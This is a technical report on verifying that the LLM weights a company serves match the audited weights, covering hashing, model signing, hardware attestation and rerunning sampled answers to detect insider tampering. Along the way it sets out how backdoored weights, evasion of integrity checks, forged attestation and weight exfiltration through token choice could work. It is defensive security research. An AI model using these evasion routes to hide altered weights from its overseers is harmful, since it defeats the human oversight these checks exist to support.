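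Anyone with a trusted copy of the root can verify one chunk without seeing the others. They hash the chunk, join the result to its neighbor's digest, hash again, and repeat until they reach the root. The proof contains one neighboring digest per level, so it has 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total.

To locate an edit, an investigator computes the tree for the suspect copy and compares it with a stored tree for the approved one. The stored tree has about 2.1 million digests and takes up 64 mebibytes. If the roots differ, the investigator compares the two digests below the suspect root with their counterparts in the stored tree. A matching digest means the data beneath it is unchanged. If only one chunk has changed, the first step rules out half a tebibyte, ten steps narrow the search to one gibibyte, and 20 steps leave only the altered chunk. With 16-bit weights, that chunk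 holds 524,288 numbers, which the investigator can compare one by one with the approved values. If several chunks have changed, the investigator follows each branch that doesn't match.

The search is quick, but computing the suspect copy's tree requires reading every byte. Checking a random selection of chunks would save time, but small edits would be easier to miss, which is also the main weakness of behavioral tests. In the usual file layout, the seven neurons that Lazarus changed would affect about 110 of the model's roughly 15,600 one-mebibyte chunks. A check of 100 random chunks would have about a 51% chance of finding that edit and a 0.6% chance of finding a single changed bit.

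### How model signing works

Storing a digest next to the weights offers little protection, because an insider who can replace the weights may be able to replace the digest too. To address this, the person or system that approves the model signs the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An insider without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for a different digest.

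The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard way of doing this for AI models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain the format, which builds on an open-source signing project called Sigstore. The process has three steps:

1. **Hashing.** The software computes a digest for each file and lists the results in a manifest. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documentation gives SHA-256 as the default. For speed, the software can instead split large files into pieces of 1 GB and hash several at once.
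2. **Signing.** The publisher signs the whole manifest rather than each file, so nobody can replace one file with a signed file from another model. The signature goes into a separate file and leaves the model's own files unchanged. The publisher can use its own key, or have Sigstore issue a short-lived certificate tied to an identity such as an email address.
3. **Verification.** The user's software checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares each digest with the manifest. Every one must match.

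The user also has to specify whose signature to expect. Otherwise, an insider could sign the altered files under another name and the signature would still be valid. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to accept only signatures tied to a particular IBM email address.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with it between training and publication. The paper also recommends verifying the model just before loading it from disk into memory, even if someone already verified it after download.

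### Who signs models, and who checks them?

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog, according to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs them just before publication, so an edit made after training but before signing would receive a valid signature unless an earlier check caught it. IBM began signing its Granite checkpoints with version 4.0, and its *Granite* page describes the family, now at version 4.1, as cryptographically signed. IBM's verification instructions still describe model signing as "experimental".

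Google and Kaggle, its platform for sharing datasets and models, built a prototype that automatically signs models when people upload them. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) explains that the signature includes the uploader's identity, and that Kaggle verifies the signature and displays the result. Signing this way takes almost no effort, but the signature cannot reveal changes made before the upload.

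These signatures mainly protect people who download a model. A company that serves its own model needs a similar check on the machines that run it. Prime Intellect, which trains models on computers spread around the world, built such a check for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights.

During INTELLECT-2's reinforcement learning, the training servers repeatedly sent new weights to outside machines, which used them to generate answers for the next round. Each machine downloaded the checkpoint in pieces, put it together and compared its SHA-256 digest with a reference digest from the training servers (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). If the two didn't match, the machine discarded the checkpoint and tried the next one, because the old one would probably be out of date by the time the machine had downloaded it again.

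The machines checked the assembled checkpoint but not the individual pieces, so a mismatch could not show which piece was wrong. With a Merkle tree, they could have found and replaced only the bad piece. The reference digest also reached the machines through the same relay servers as the weights. Unless the training servers signed the digest, someone who controlled a relay could have replaced both the digest and the weights.

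Operators had good reason to run this check because they risked a penalty for submitting answers from the wrong weights. But a dishonest operator could have skipped it or ignored the result, so Prime Intellect tested the submitted answers separately.

### Reference digests for converted copies

Quantizing a model changes its digest, as does merging or splitting its files. A company therefore needs a reference digest for every version it serves, along with evidence that each version came from the audited weights.

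The best evidence is a conversion that someone else can reproduce. Two teams convert the audited weights on separate machines and compare digests of the results. If the digests match, an insider could only have altered the result by tampering with both conversions in the same way, or with something they share, such as the script. Every bit has to match, so the teams need the same software, settings, random seed and sample text (some quantization methods run the model on sample text to choose their scales). They may also need the same type of chip, because different chips may add numbers in a different order, which can change the last digit of a scale. Methods that simply round each weight should be easier to reproduce.

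If a company can't reproduce a conversion, it can sign the output instead. The Coalition for Secure AI wants producers to sign every derived model, including quantized ones. It also describes signed records of the process and inputs that produced a model. For a quantized copy, a useful record would contain digests of the original weights, the conversion program, its settings and the result. But an insider who controls the conversion job could alter the weights and record the digest of the altered output. Checking the signature would show who vouched for the conversion, but it wouldn't reveal the edit, as rerunning a reproducible conversion could.

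Every round of fine-tuning or quantization requires new digests and signatures, as Spoczynski and Melara (2025) point out in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. In their example of a company with 10,000 model versions averaging 50 GB each, they estimate that an ordinary processor would need 50 to 100 hours to hash them one after another.

Changes to file layout are easier to handle. If the company records a digest for each named array of weights rather than each file, moving an array from one file to another doesn't change its digest. *gguf-hash* can compute these digests for GGUF files, and Gan and Ghodsi's software can produce a digest for each layer. Sigstore's library supports only files and pieces of files, though its documentation mentions arrays as a possible addition.

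Digests of whole arrays stop matching when the loading program divides an array among several chips. Serving software may also merge or rearrange arrays to speed up the arithmetic. The company can get reference digests for these versions by loading the approved checkpoint on a trusted machine with the same software and recording a digest of what each chip should hold.

### What lies outside the digest

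A digest of the weights doesn't cover the prompt template, the settings or any adapter. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates and supporting files and leaves the signed weights intact. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but according to the paper this practice is rare on sites that share open models, where people treat templates as freely editable.

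The OpenSSF format can cover configuration files and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) as well as weights. Sigstore's library lets users exclude files from the manifest. Excluded files can change without affecting the check's result, which is reasonable for a README but risky for anything the model loads, so someone other than the deployment team should approve the list of exclusions.

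Adapters need their own digests and a signed record of which adapter belongs with which base model. A list of approved adapters isn't enough, because an adapter that is safe with one model may behave differently with another. The inference code needs a similar check. The manifest still wouldn't cover a system prompt that another program assembles for each request.

### Approval does not show that a model is safe

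A signature shows that someone with access to the key approved a particular set of files. The Coalition for Secure AI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. If the approved version already contains a backdoor, every later signature check will still pass as long as the files are unchanged.

The Coalition suggests that a company could also sign a model's test results, which would stop anyone from changing the scores later or attaching them to different weights. Signing the results would not make the tests better at finding a rare trigger.

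A valid signature doesn't show that a model is the current version. An insider could replace today's model with an older one that the company signed before discovering a safety problem in it. The older model would still pass the signature check unless the company had revoked its signature or the server required a specific digest. Checking for the exact digest approved for each server is therefore safer than accepting any model the company has signed.

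An insider who can get an altered file signed doesn't need to break the hash function, so the protection depends on who controls the signing keys.

### Between the check and the chip's memory

Suppose a server verifies a checkpoint on disk, then reads the file again to load it. An insider could replace the file in between, or change the weights after they reach the accelerator. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Spoczynski and Melara describe this gap as a weakness of the usual arrangement, in which a CPU checks the weights before a GPU uses them. They also warn that slow checks encourage companies to reuse an earlier "verified" result, even though the weights may have changed since.

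Gan and Ghodsi narrowed the gap by computing the digest on the GPU, from the weights already in its memory. This catches changes made to the files on disk or to the weights as they are loaded onto the GPU. They tested it on five models, the largest being GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion weights. The version that hashed the weights in place needed only 54 MB of memory on top of that model's 8.6 GB.

Their threat model covers tampering until the weights enter GPU memory. It assumes that the person running the check is honest and that nobody changes the weights afterward, but an insider with administrator access could violate both assumptions. Repeating the check while the model is running would help detect later changes, provided it reads GPU memory rather than the files on disk.

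### What would rehashing cost?

Sigstore published timings for an early version of its software, each from a single run. On a machine with 48 virtual processors, verifying a 14 GB model took 1.8 seconds when the software hashed 1 GB pieces in parallel, and 11.8 seconds with an older method. On a machine with two virtual processors, verification took about two minutes.

The table shows how long it would take to hash one tebibyte of weights (about 1.1 terabytes) at those speeds, assuming that time grows in proportion to size and storage can supply the data fast enough. The last row assumes that eight GPUs each hash a different eighth of the model (137 GB) at 20 GB per second.

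| Hardware | Total speed | Time for one tebibyte |
|---|---|---|
| 2 virtual processors | 0.11 GB/s | 2.7 hours |
| 48 virtual processors, older method | 1.2 GB/s | 15 minutes |
| 48 virtual processors, parallel pieces | 7.8 GB/s | 2.4 minutes |
| 8 GPUs (assumed speed) | 160 GB/s | 7 seconds |

The GPU speed is a guess, probably a conservative one. Gan and Ghodsi report that an ordinary CPU took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, depending on the hash function, and that their GPU software was up to 269 times faster. These figures suggest a top speed of nearly 90 GB per second. The speedup was much smaller for SHA-256, at most 30 times in their main tests, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it.

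Checking the hashes when the server loads the weights should therefore be affordable, because the server has to read the files anyway and can hash each piece as it arrives. If storage supplies 5 GB per second, reading one tebibyte takes about 3.7 minutes, and 48 virtual processors could keep up. At an assumed price of 5 cents per virtual processor per hour, the hashing would cost about 9 cents.

Periodic checks of the accelerators' memory would also take little server time if the assumed GPU speed is realistic. Pausing each server for 7 seconds every hour would use 0.19% of its time, or about the capacity of two servers in a fleet of 1,000. However, Spoczynski and Melara estimate that checking a model approaching one terabyte can take tens of minutes on ordinary processors, which would make hourly checks on them much less practical.

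Hourly checks would almost certainly catch an edit that stayed in place all day, provided that the checking program reports accurately. If the checks come at random times, averaging one an hour, they have only about an 8% chance of catching an edit that lasts five minutes. If they come at fixed times, an insider who knows the schedule can restore the original weights before each check.

The program that computes the digest normally runs on the server it is checking, so an administrator who can alter the weights may also be able to make the program report the expected digest, which isn't secret. The company can make this harder by sending a new random number with each check and requiring the server to hash it together with the weights, so that an old answer no longer works. But the administrator could keep an unaltered copy of the weights for the checks and use the altered copy to answer users.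 To rule this out, the company needs evidence of which copy the model is using, and that evidence must come from something the administrator cannot alter, such as secure hardware.

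## Can secure hardware prove which weights are running?

Secure hardware can provide good evidence that a server loaded a particular set of weights if the server's software hashes those weights and nobody has stolen the chip's signing key. However, most of the systems that companies have described attest to software, and their makers don't mention a hash of the weights. The evidence is also much weaker if an insider has physical access to the machine.

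### How remote attestation works

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about the software and data loaded on a machine. In remote attestation, a verifier somewhere else requests this statement and checks it, without having to trust the machine's administrator. There are five steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key, as the Trusted Computing Group explains in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026). The certificate lets anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
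2. As the machine starts, each layer of software is hashed before it runs. The digests, called measurements, go into registers that software can add to but not rewrite.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements and the nonce.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with the expected values.

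In the notation of Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, the signed report is:

σ = Sign_sk(Hash(code), nonce)

Here sk is the secret key in the chip. The nonce stops an insider from replaying a report produced before someone altered the machine.

The registers work because of how they store each new measurement:

new value = H(old value ‖ digest of the next layer)

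If an insider alters the operating system, the start-up firmware hashes the altered version before running it, so the register holds the wrong value before the insider's code gets control. That code can add more digests to the register, but it can't use them to restore the expected value without breaking the hash function.

The verifier also needs the expected values. It can compute them if the software is open source and anyone can rebuild it exactly. Otherwise, the developer has to supply them. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out that the verifier then learns only that software with a given digest is running, and must trust the developer about what that software does. An insider who can add an entry to the list of expected values can therefore get altered software accepted without attacking the hardware.

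### Extending attestation to the accelerator

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated environment that the machine's administrator cannot read or alter by ordinary means. For language models, the practical kind is a confidential virtual machine, which runs a whole operating system in memory that the processor encrypts and isolates from the host. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

The weights are used in GPU memory, so a confidential virtual machine isn't enough by itself. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential-computing mode in which the GPU signs evidence about its own firmware and settings, and the hardware encrypts the link between the GPU and the CPU. The verifier then needs evidence from both chips. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes this combined check for an encrypted service that the company sells. The check tests whether the hardware is genuine, debugging is off,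 confidential mode is on and the software is the approved version. An NVIDIA service compares the GPU's measurements with values that NVIDIA has signed.

The signed report must also describe the machine that answers users. In Cohere's design, the virtual machine creates a pair of encryption keys when it starts. It keeps the private key in protected memory and puts the public key in the report. Customers' software checks the report and encrypts each request with that public key. If an insider diverts the requests to another server with altered weights, that server can't decrypt them. Tinfoil, a company that hosts models in enclaves, uses the same technique.

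Secure hardware can stop an administrator from passing the checks with a clean copy of the weights while users get an altered one, but only if its attestation report covers the weights as well as the software.

In NVIDIA's reference design, the model's owner encrypts the weights before delivering them, and a key service releases the decryption key only to an approved environment. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the evidence for this decision covers the processor, GPU, guest operating system, workload, runtime policy and identity. The design mainly keeps the weights secret. Releasing the key shows that approved software can open the file, but someone still has to check that the file holds the audited weights.

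### Getting the weights into the report

Start-up measurements usually miss the weights because the server loads them from disk later. There are two main ways to include them.

Tinfoil (2026) commits to a hash of the weights before they load. Its Modelwrap software packs a model into a read-only disk image, computes a Merkle tree over 4 KB blocks and puts the root digest in the operating system's start-up settings. The hardware measures those settings, so its attestation report covers the root digest. As the inference server reads the weights, a part of Linux called dm-verity checks each block against the root digest. If even one bit is wrong, the server gets an error instead of the data. Android phones have used dm-verity to check their system files since 2013.

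If an insider replaced Tinfoil's stored copy of a model with one that contained a 172-kilobyte edit, the size of Lazarus, the altered blocks would fail the check and the server could not load them. The insider could rebuild the tree to match the edit, but then the root digest in the report would change and customers' software would reject it.

The hash tree adds about 0.8% to storage, because each 4,096-byte block needs a 32-byte digest. Checking every block made the first read of a model take about 80% longer in Tinfoil's tests on fast storage. With that slowdown, loading one tebibyte from storage that reads 5 GB per second would take about 6.6 minutes instead of 3.7. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the model runs at full speed.

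The other approach is for the server software to hash the weights as it loads them and add the digest to the attestation evidence. Imamura describes this for a company that keeps its weights secret but publishes its server code. The hardware attests to which server code is running, so a verifier who has read that code can trust the digest without seeing the weights. This fails if a flaw in the code lets an insider make it report the wrong digest.

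Duddu and He built a system of this kind and timed it on an NVIDIA H100 GPU with Intel TDX. Hashing a model with 7 to 9 billion weights took 58 to 65 seconds. The system did this once, at start-up. If the 8-billion-weight model used two bytes per weight, the system hashed about 0.27 GB per second, and at that speed a one-tebibyte model would take more than an hour. Hashing pieces in parallel, as Sigstore's software can, should be much faster.

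Their system can also attest to individual answers. It signs a record that ties together the system prompt, the input, the digest of the weights and the output:

σ_answer = Sign_sk(Hash(prompt, σ_input, σ_weights, output), nonce)

Having the hardware sign these records added 0.02% to 0.18% to the running time. The overhead was at most 0.014% when the hardware attested only once, to a signing key created inside the enclave, and that key signed later records. These percentages are low partly because the system was slow. One application took more than 10 seconds per answer because another model checked every output for leaks. In another application, attestation took 6 to 11 milliseconds per participant, which would be about 1% of a one-second answer.

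### Tying a test result to secret weights

Outside evaluators may want proof that a company is serving the same weights that passed a test, but the company may refuse to share them. Imamura's "attestable audit" is designed for this situation.

The test program is public, and it runs inside an enclave with a confidential GPU. The company gives it the secret weights. The program hashes them, runs the test and creates a record, which for a language model contains essentially three things:

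d = (digest of the weights, test settings, result)

The hardware signs a report that contains the digest of d and the measurement of the test program. An evaluator can use this report to check that the expected program ran on genuine hardware and produced that result. When the company later serves the model, the evaluator compares the digest in d with the one in the serving machine's report. If they match, the served weights are the ones that got the score. An insider who swapped the model between testing and deployment would cause a mismatch.

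The company can reuse the signed result for every server that runs the same weights. The result doesn't need a nonce because it describes a finished test, but the serving machine's own report still does.

Imamura warns that a company could run many audits and show evaluators only the good results. Evaluators should therefore choose the test settings themselves. As with any signed test result, a model with a rare trigger could still pass.

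Imamura has demonstrated the method only on a Python script, using a security scanner inside an Intel enclave. The paper sketches a version for language models but doesn't measure its overhead.

In a related project, Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, used an enclave at a more realistic scale. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how the think tank ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs in confidential mode and attached tools that recorded the model's internal activity. An auditor could use the same setup to examine a secret model without being able to copy it, and without the company seeing the details of the auditor's tests.

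### Which systems measure the weights?

Tinfoil is the only provider in the table whose documents clearly describe a check on the weights.

| System | What its maker describes checking | Does this include the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | Start-up code, operating system, configuration and model files | Yes, on every read from disk |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Firmware, operating system, inference workload, container policy and GPU software | Not named |
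| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Published, Apple-approved software | Not mentioned |
| NVIDIA reference design | Processor, GPU, guest system, workload, runtime policy and identity | Encrypted for delivery, but not listed in the evidence |

For an open model, anyone can download the published files, run Modelwrap and compare the root digest with the one in Tinfoil's report. If the model is secret, customers can confirm only that the digest hasn't changed. The company that owns the weights can compute the digest from its approved checkpoint, as it would need to do to catch an insider.

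Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for its phones and computers. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Apple promised that users' devices would send data only to servers that attested to running publicly listed software. The software goes into a public log that Apple can add to but not secretly rewrite. An Apple employee could still get a harmful version approved, but this would leave a public record.

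In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centers, using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's announcement, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, promises that the company will publish all the binaries (compiled programs) and that its devices will trust only software it has approved. It also says the full set of protections will arrive gradually during a summer preview. If the weights are part of a measured software image, attestation would cover them too, but Apple doesn't address this in the announcement.

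Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* explains that the measurements cover a read-only system disk and the rules for which containers may run. Weights stored on that disk or inside an approved container would presumably be covered, while weights loaded from elsewhere would need a separate check. Cohere also warns customers not to rely on the green shield in its web app, because nothing ties it to the machine that handled a particular request. Software on the customer's side does the actual check and refuses to connect if attestation fails.

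Anthropic has published a paper on the design principles and security risks of confidential inference. In the design, the enclave signs proof that it is running the expected code, and debugging features are off so that nobody can use them to monitor or alter the computation. But the paper covers only the model's confidentiality during inference. None of these documents shows a frontier laboratory attesting to the weights it serves.

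In September 2026 the company OPAQUE introduced the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips. It therefore shows how the software would make decisions, but not that a working accelerator can supply the evidence the software needs.

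### Accelerator support and cost

Imamura lists three generations of NVIDIA GPUs that can run inside enclaves: Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200), Blackwell and Rubin. A company that also runs its models on Google's and Amazon's own AI chips, as Anthropic does, would need equivalent evidence from those chips. Otherwise an insider could alter the copies on the chips that lack attestation.

In ordinary use, confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs typically adds about 5% to 7% to running time, according to McCann-Sayles and Verma. The GPU calculates at full speed, and most of the slowdown comes from encrypting its communication with the CPU. Serving software normally minimizes this communication by recording the hundreds of operations needed for one token and replaying them with a single instruction.

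Pour Demain's inspection tools couldn't use that shortcut because they had to copy out the model's internal activity as each layer ran. With the tools attached, confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by 33.4%, compared with 6.7% in normal use. In another set of timings, the figures were 38.3% and 11.1%. With the shortcut off and no tools attached, confidential mode still slowed the model by 33.1%, so the tools added little to that slowdown. Losing the shortcut had a much larger effect, making the model more than three times slower even without confidential mode. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning the shortcut off only for the layers under inspection, although nobody on the project had tried this yet.

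An extra 5% to 7% is a real expense for a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips, but paying it would rule out many changes an administrator can make today. The 33% figure matters much less because it applies to occasional audits, not everyday service.

### Changes after the weights load

A nonce proves that the chip signed the report recently, but not that anyone measured the weights recently. In Duddu and He's system, a report signed today can contain a digest computed when the server started weeks ago. Tinfoil's check also ends once the weights are in GPU memory.

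A fresh attestation report shows that the machine is still running in an approved configuration. But the start-up measurements in the report record what the machine loaded, and a later change to the GPU's memory wouldn't alter them. Cohere therefore slightly overstates its attestation results when it describes them as reflecting "the environment's current state".

*Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026), from the security company Stealthium, demonstrates a change of this kind, in which a malicious software module rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory and corrupted its answers. The paper also explains why security tools that monitor only the CPU miss such attacks. Stealthium sells a GPU monitoring tool, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. It describes its method for detecting the weight changes themselves as ongoing research.

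An enclave makes this attack harder because an administrator outside it can't write to its memory or start an unapproved program inside it. The insider would have to get harmful code into the approved software, exploit a flaw in that software, or misuse one of its features. For example, if the approved configuration lets operators add adapters to a running server, an insider with that access could change the model's behavior without affecting any start-up measurement or the digest of the main weights.

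The server could reduce this risk by rehashing the weights in GPU memory whenever it receives a new nonce, which should take only seconds if the GPUs do the hashing. This would be more convincing than the same check on an ordinary server, because the hardware would attest to the program doing the hashing. The check would still fail if the insider took control of that program after start-up.

Restarting servers often would also help, since each restart repeats the measurements. On Google's machines, Apple regularly replaces the running copy of its shared inference software, which should at least limit how long an attacker can control that copy.

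### Physical access

All of this depends on the chip's key staying secret. Imamura describes TEE.fail, an attack published at a 2026 security conference. In the attack, researchers with physical access to a machine used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the signing keys of current enclave platforms. Anyone who has such a key can forge attestation reports.

A forged report can contain any measurements and any digest of the weights. It can also contain a public key that the attacker controls, so customers would encrypt their requests to the wrong machine. A forged audit certificate could give a harmful model an excellent score. The manufacturer can revoke a compromised key, but only after somebody discovers the theft.

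Many designs' guarantees don't cover physical attacks. Imamura excludes them from the main analysis. Duddu and He exclude side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing or power use. Cohere's *Security Model* covers a malicious host system and insiders who try to read customers' data, but lists "deep physical access" as a remaining risk. Cohere's examples are electromagnetic analysis and invasive probing of chips, which seem to require a well-equipped laboratory. TEE.fail suggests that far more people could carry out a physical attack.

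The risk from physical attacks depends on the insider's job. An engineer who manages servers remotely can't carry out a physical attack without help, so attestation is still a strong obstacle. A data center technician may have hours alone with the hardware, and could also be working for the engineer or a foreign government.

Imamura recommends that a neutral third party host the machines that run attestable audits, and suggests cloud providers because they tightly control access to their buildings. Outside hosting could also help when serving models to users. If an AI company rents its servers, the employees who can change its software usually can't touch the chips, while the cloud provider's technicians can touch the chips but don't control the software approvals. A company that runs its own data centers would have to separate these roles among its own staff.

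Apple has taken further precautions for the servers in Google's data centers. It keeps a tamper-evident list of all the hardware in the service. If verifiers accept only machines on that list, a key stolen from a chip in any other machine should be useless, although one stolen from a listed machine would still work. Apple also requires evidence from at least two independent manufacturers for components that could leak users' data, so an attacker would have to defeat both manufacturers' hardware. But this requirement may not cover a component that could change a model's answers without leaking any data.

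### Firmware and management processors

An insider may be able to alter the software built into a server's components without touching a chip. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium argued that a running model depends on many layers, including firmware, memory controllers and the management processors that administrators use to control servers remotely. It said each layer gives an attacker a chance to bias the model (Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*). A subtle change could, for example, make a coding model more likely to choose unsafe software components.

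Garland (2026) reports in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* that Eclypsium worked with NVIDIA to demonstrate that compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it. Lyngaas (2026) describes the effect in a CNN report as chatbots giving users faulty and dangerous answers. Eclypsium sells firmware protection, but NVIDIA's involvement makes the demonstration harder to dismiss as marketing.

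Attestation deals with part of this problem. Geller describes the host machine as the easiest target, and a confidential virtual machine is designed to stay secure even if the host is malicious. The verifier can also check the firmware on the processor and GPU. The documentation for Cohere's service includes both in its list of measured components, but not the server's management processor. Apple's stated approach goes further and treats everything from the firmware up through the host system as something it must verify.

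Measuring firmware identifies the installed version but doesn't establish that the version is secure. Some firmware is closed source, so Cohere and its customers have to trust the manufacturer's description of it. When Intel's evidence shows that a machine lacks the latest security updates, Cohere's app displays a warning instead of a failure, because the missing updates may not matter for that service. An insider in charge of updates could exploit this by leaving a known flaw unpatched on the machines they planned to attack.

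## Can answers already given be checked against the approved weights?

A company can rerun some of its users' requests on the audited weights and check whether those weights could have produced the answers users received. This check can catch a backdoor that no test prompt triggers, even if an insider changed the weights after the server's last hash or attestation. The check is much less useful against an attack that happens only once or twice, because the company will usually recheck only a small share of its traffic.

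### Rerunning a request

The company logs requests and answers and picks some at random to check. A trusted machine outside the deployment team's control loads the audited weights and runs the model on each request followed by the answer the user received. For each token in the answer, it calculates the model's logits at that position and compares them with the token the server chose.

The trusted machine already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens together instead of generating them one at a time, as the original server had to. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) say in *DiFR* that this often gives three to five times the throughput. Rechecking every answer would therefore add roughly 20% to 33% to the compute used to generate text, plus the compute needed to read the prompts again. Rechecking one answer in a thousand would take almost no extra compute.

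A rerun uses the user's request, so it includes the trigger that fixed test prompts lack. Suppose an insider edits an agent's weights so that it runs a planned command when it sees a certain date in the terminal. In the rerun, the approved weights receive the same date but would have continued the user's task, so they give the start of the command a very low probability. The company can notice the low probability without knowing the trigger or recognizing the command as harmful.

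The evidence may be concentrated in the first few tokens, because once the trusted machine has processed half of a command, even the audited weights may predict the rest.

The trusted machine should build its input from the user's text and the approved system prompt. If it copied the input the server logged, it would miss any change an insider made to the system prompt.

### The chance of sampling a harmful answer

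If the company rechecks a random share s of requests and the harmful behavior occurs k times, the probability that the sample includes at least one case is:

1 − (1 − s)^k

| Share rechecked | 1 occurrence | 10 occurrences | 100 occurrences | 1,000 occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

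These figures assume the check recognizes every harmful answer in the sample. If it recognizes only half of them, the effective value of s halves, and the 63% in the top row falls to 39%.

Rechecking 0.1% of answers is unlikely to catch an insider who needs the backdoor to work only once. But the company could recheck every command that an agent tries to run with administrator rights, even if it only samples other output. If it held each command until the check finished, staff could stop an attack that ordinary sampling would reveal only afterward.

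### How much difference should the check allow?

At temperatures above 0, an honest answer will sometimes contain an unlikely token. The company can remove most of this uncertainty by recording the random seed. Many serving programs add a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each token's logit and pick the token with the highest total. With the same seed, the trusted machine can reproduce those random numbers. Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, then calculates a margin for each served token:

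margin = max_i(z_i + T·g_i) − (z_c + T·g_c)

Here z_i is the logit of token i on the audited weights, g_i is its random number, T is the temperature and c is the token that the user received. An example at temperature 1 shows how to read the result:

| Token | Logit | Random number | Total | Margin if the server chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 0 |
| B | 4.3 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
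| C | −6.0 | 0.5 | −5.5 | 10.7 |

The audited weights would have chosen A. Numerical noise could easily explain B, but it is very unlikely to explain C.

To set the tolerance, the company measures the margins of honest answers on its normal hardware. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. For Llama 3.1 8B on a single type of GPU, about one honest token in 100,000 had a margin above 4.3. If the company flagged every answer containing such a token, an honest 500-token answer would have about a 0.5% chance of causing a false alarm, so rechecking a million such answers a day would produce about 5,000.

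Those margins don't include about 4 in 10,000 honest tokens that the sampling filters ruled out on the rerun. These filters remove improbable tokens before the random choice, and most of the tokens they ruled out were presumably close to a cutoff. A rule that flagged every answer containing such a token would flag about 18% of honest 500-token answers, so the company would need a way to separate false alarms from real ones. It could rerun flagged requests, or look for servers with unusually many alarms, since noise should affect identical servers about equally.

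Without the seed, a verifier can only judge how probable the served tokens were. Karvonen and colleagues found that detecting changes such as quantization this way took roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples as with the seed. An attacker could also defeat a check on the average probability by adjusting the temperature.

Any tolerance in the check leaves an attacker some freedom. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* measures this freedom for a different attack, in which a compromised server leaks the weights by hiding data in its choice of tokens. On a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the check reduced the amount of data an attacker could hide at least 200-fold, with a false-positive rate below 1%. An insider who wants to influence answers faces a similar limit, but an edit that changes only close choices, such as which of two equally plausible software packages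 a coding agent installs, might stay within the tolerance on any single answer.

### How small a change has this method detected?

Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. The table shows results for the hardest of the three, Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the tolerance had to cover normal differences between two types of GPU. The scores are AUCs that count only thresholds with a false-positive rate below 1%. As before, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

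| Change | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights quantized to 4 bits | 0.792 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Saved attention data stored in 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

When the verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software as the server, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change. With a different software library, an honest run of this model had an average margin of 0.06, higher than the 0.05 for the model quantized to 4 bits. A company should therefore match the trusted machine to its servers as closely as it can.

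None of these tests involved a small edit to the weights. The closest to a backdoor's rare effects was a simulated bug that ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the top few. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average margin did not reveal the mildest version of this bug, but a score that counted only the largest margins detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A backdoor would affect far fewer than 1% of tokens, but the first token of an unexpected command should also stand out more than a token that was already among the top two. Running the check on triggered answers from Lazarus would be a simple way to test whether it detects a backdoor.

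The method also works on public services that host open models, and it needs no seed at temperature 0. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies hosting Llama 3.1 8B. Groq and Silicon Flow gave results consistent with their advertised settings, while Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. Investigators would have to rule out causes like this before blaming an insider.

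Many companies speed up generation by having a small model propose tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a way to recheck answers produced this way, but they haven't tested it. For the recheck to work, the server would need to log how it chose each token.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal activity

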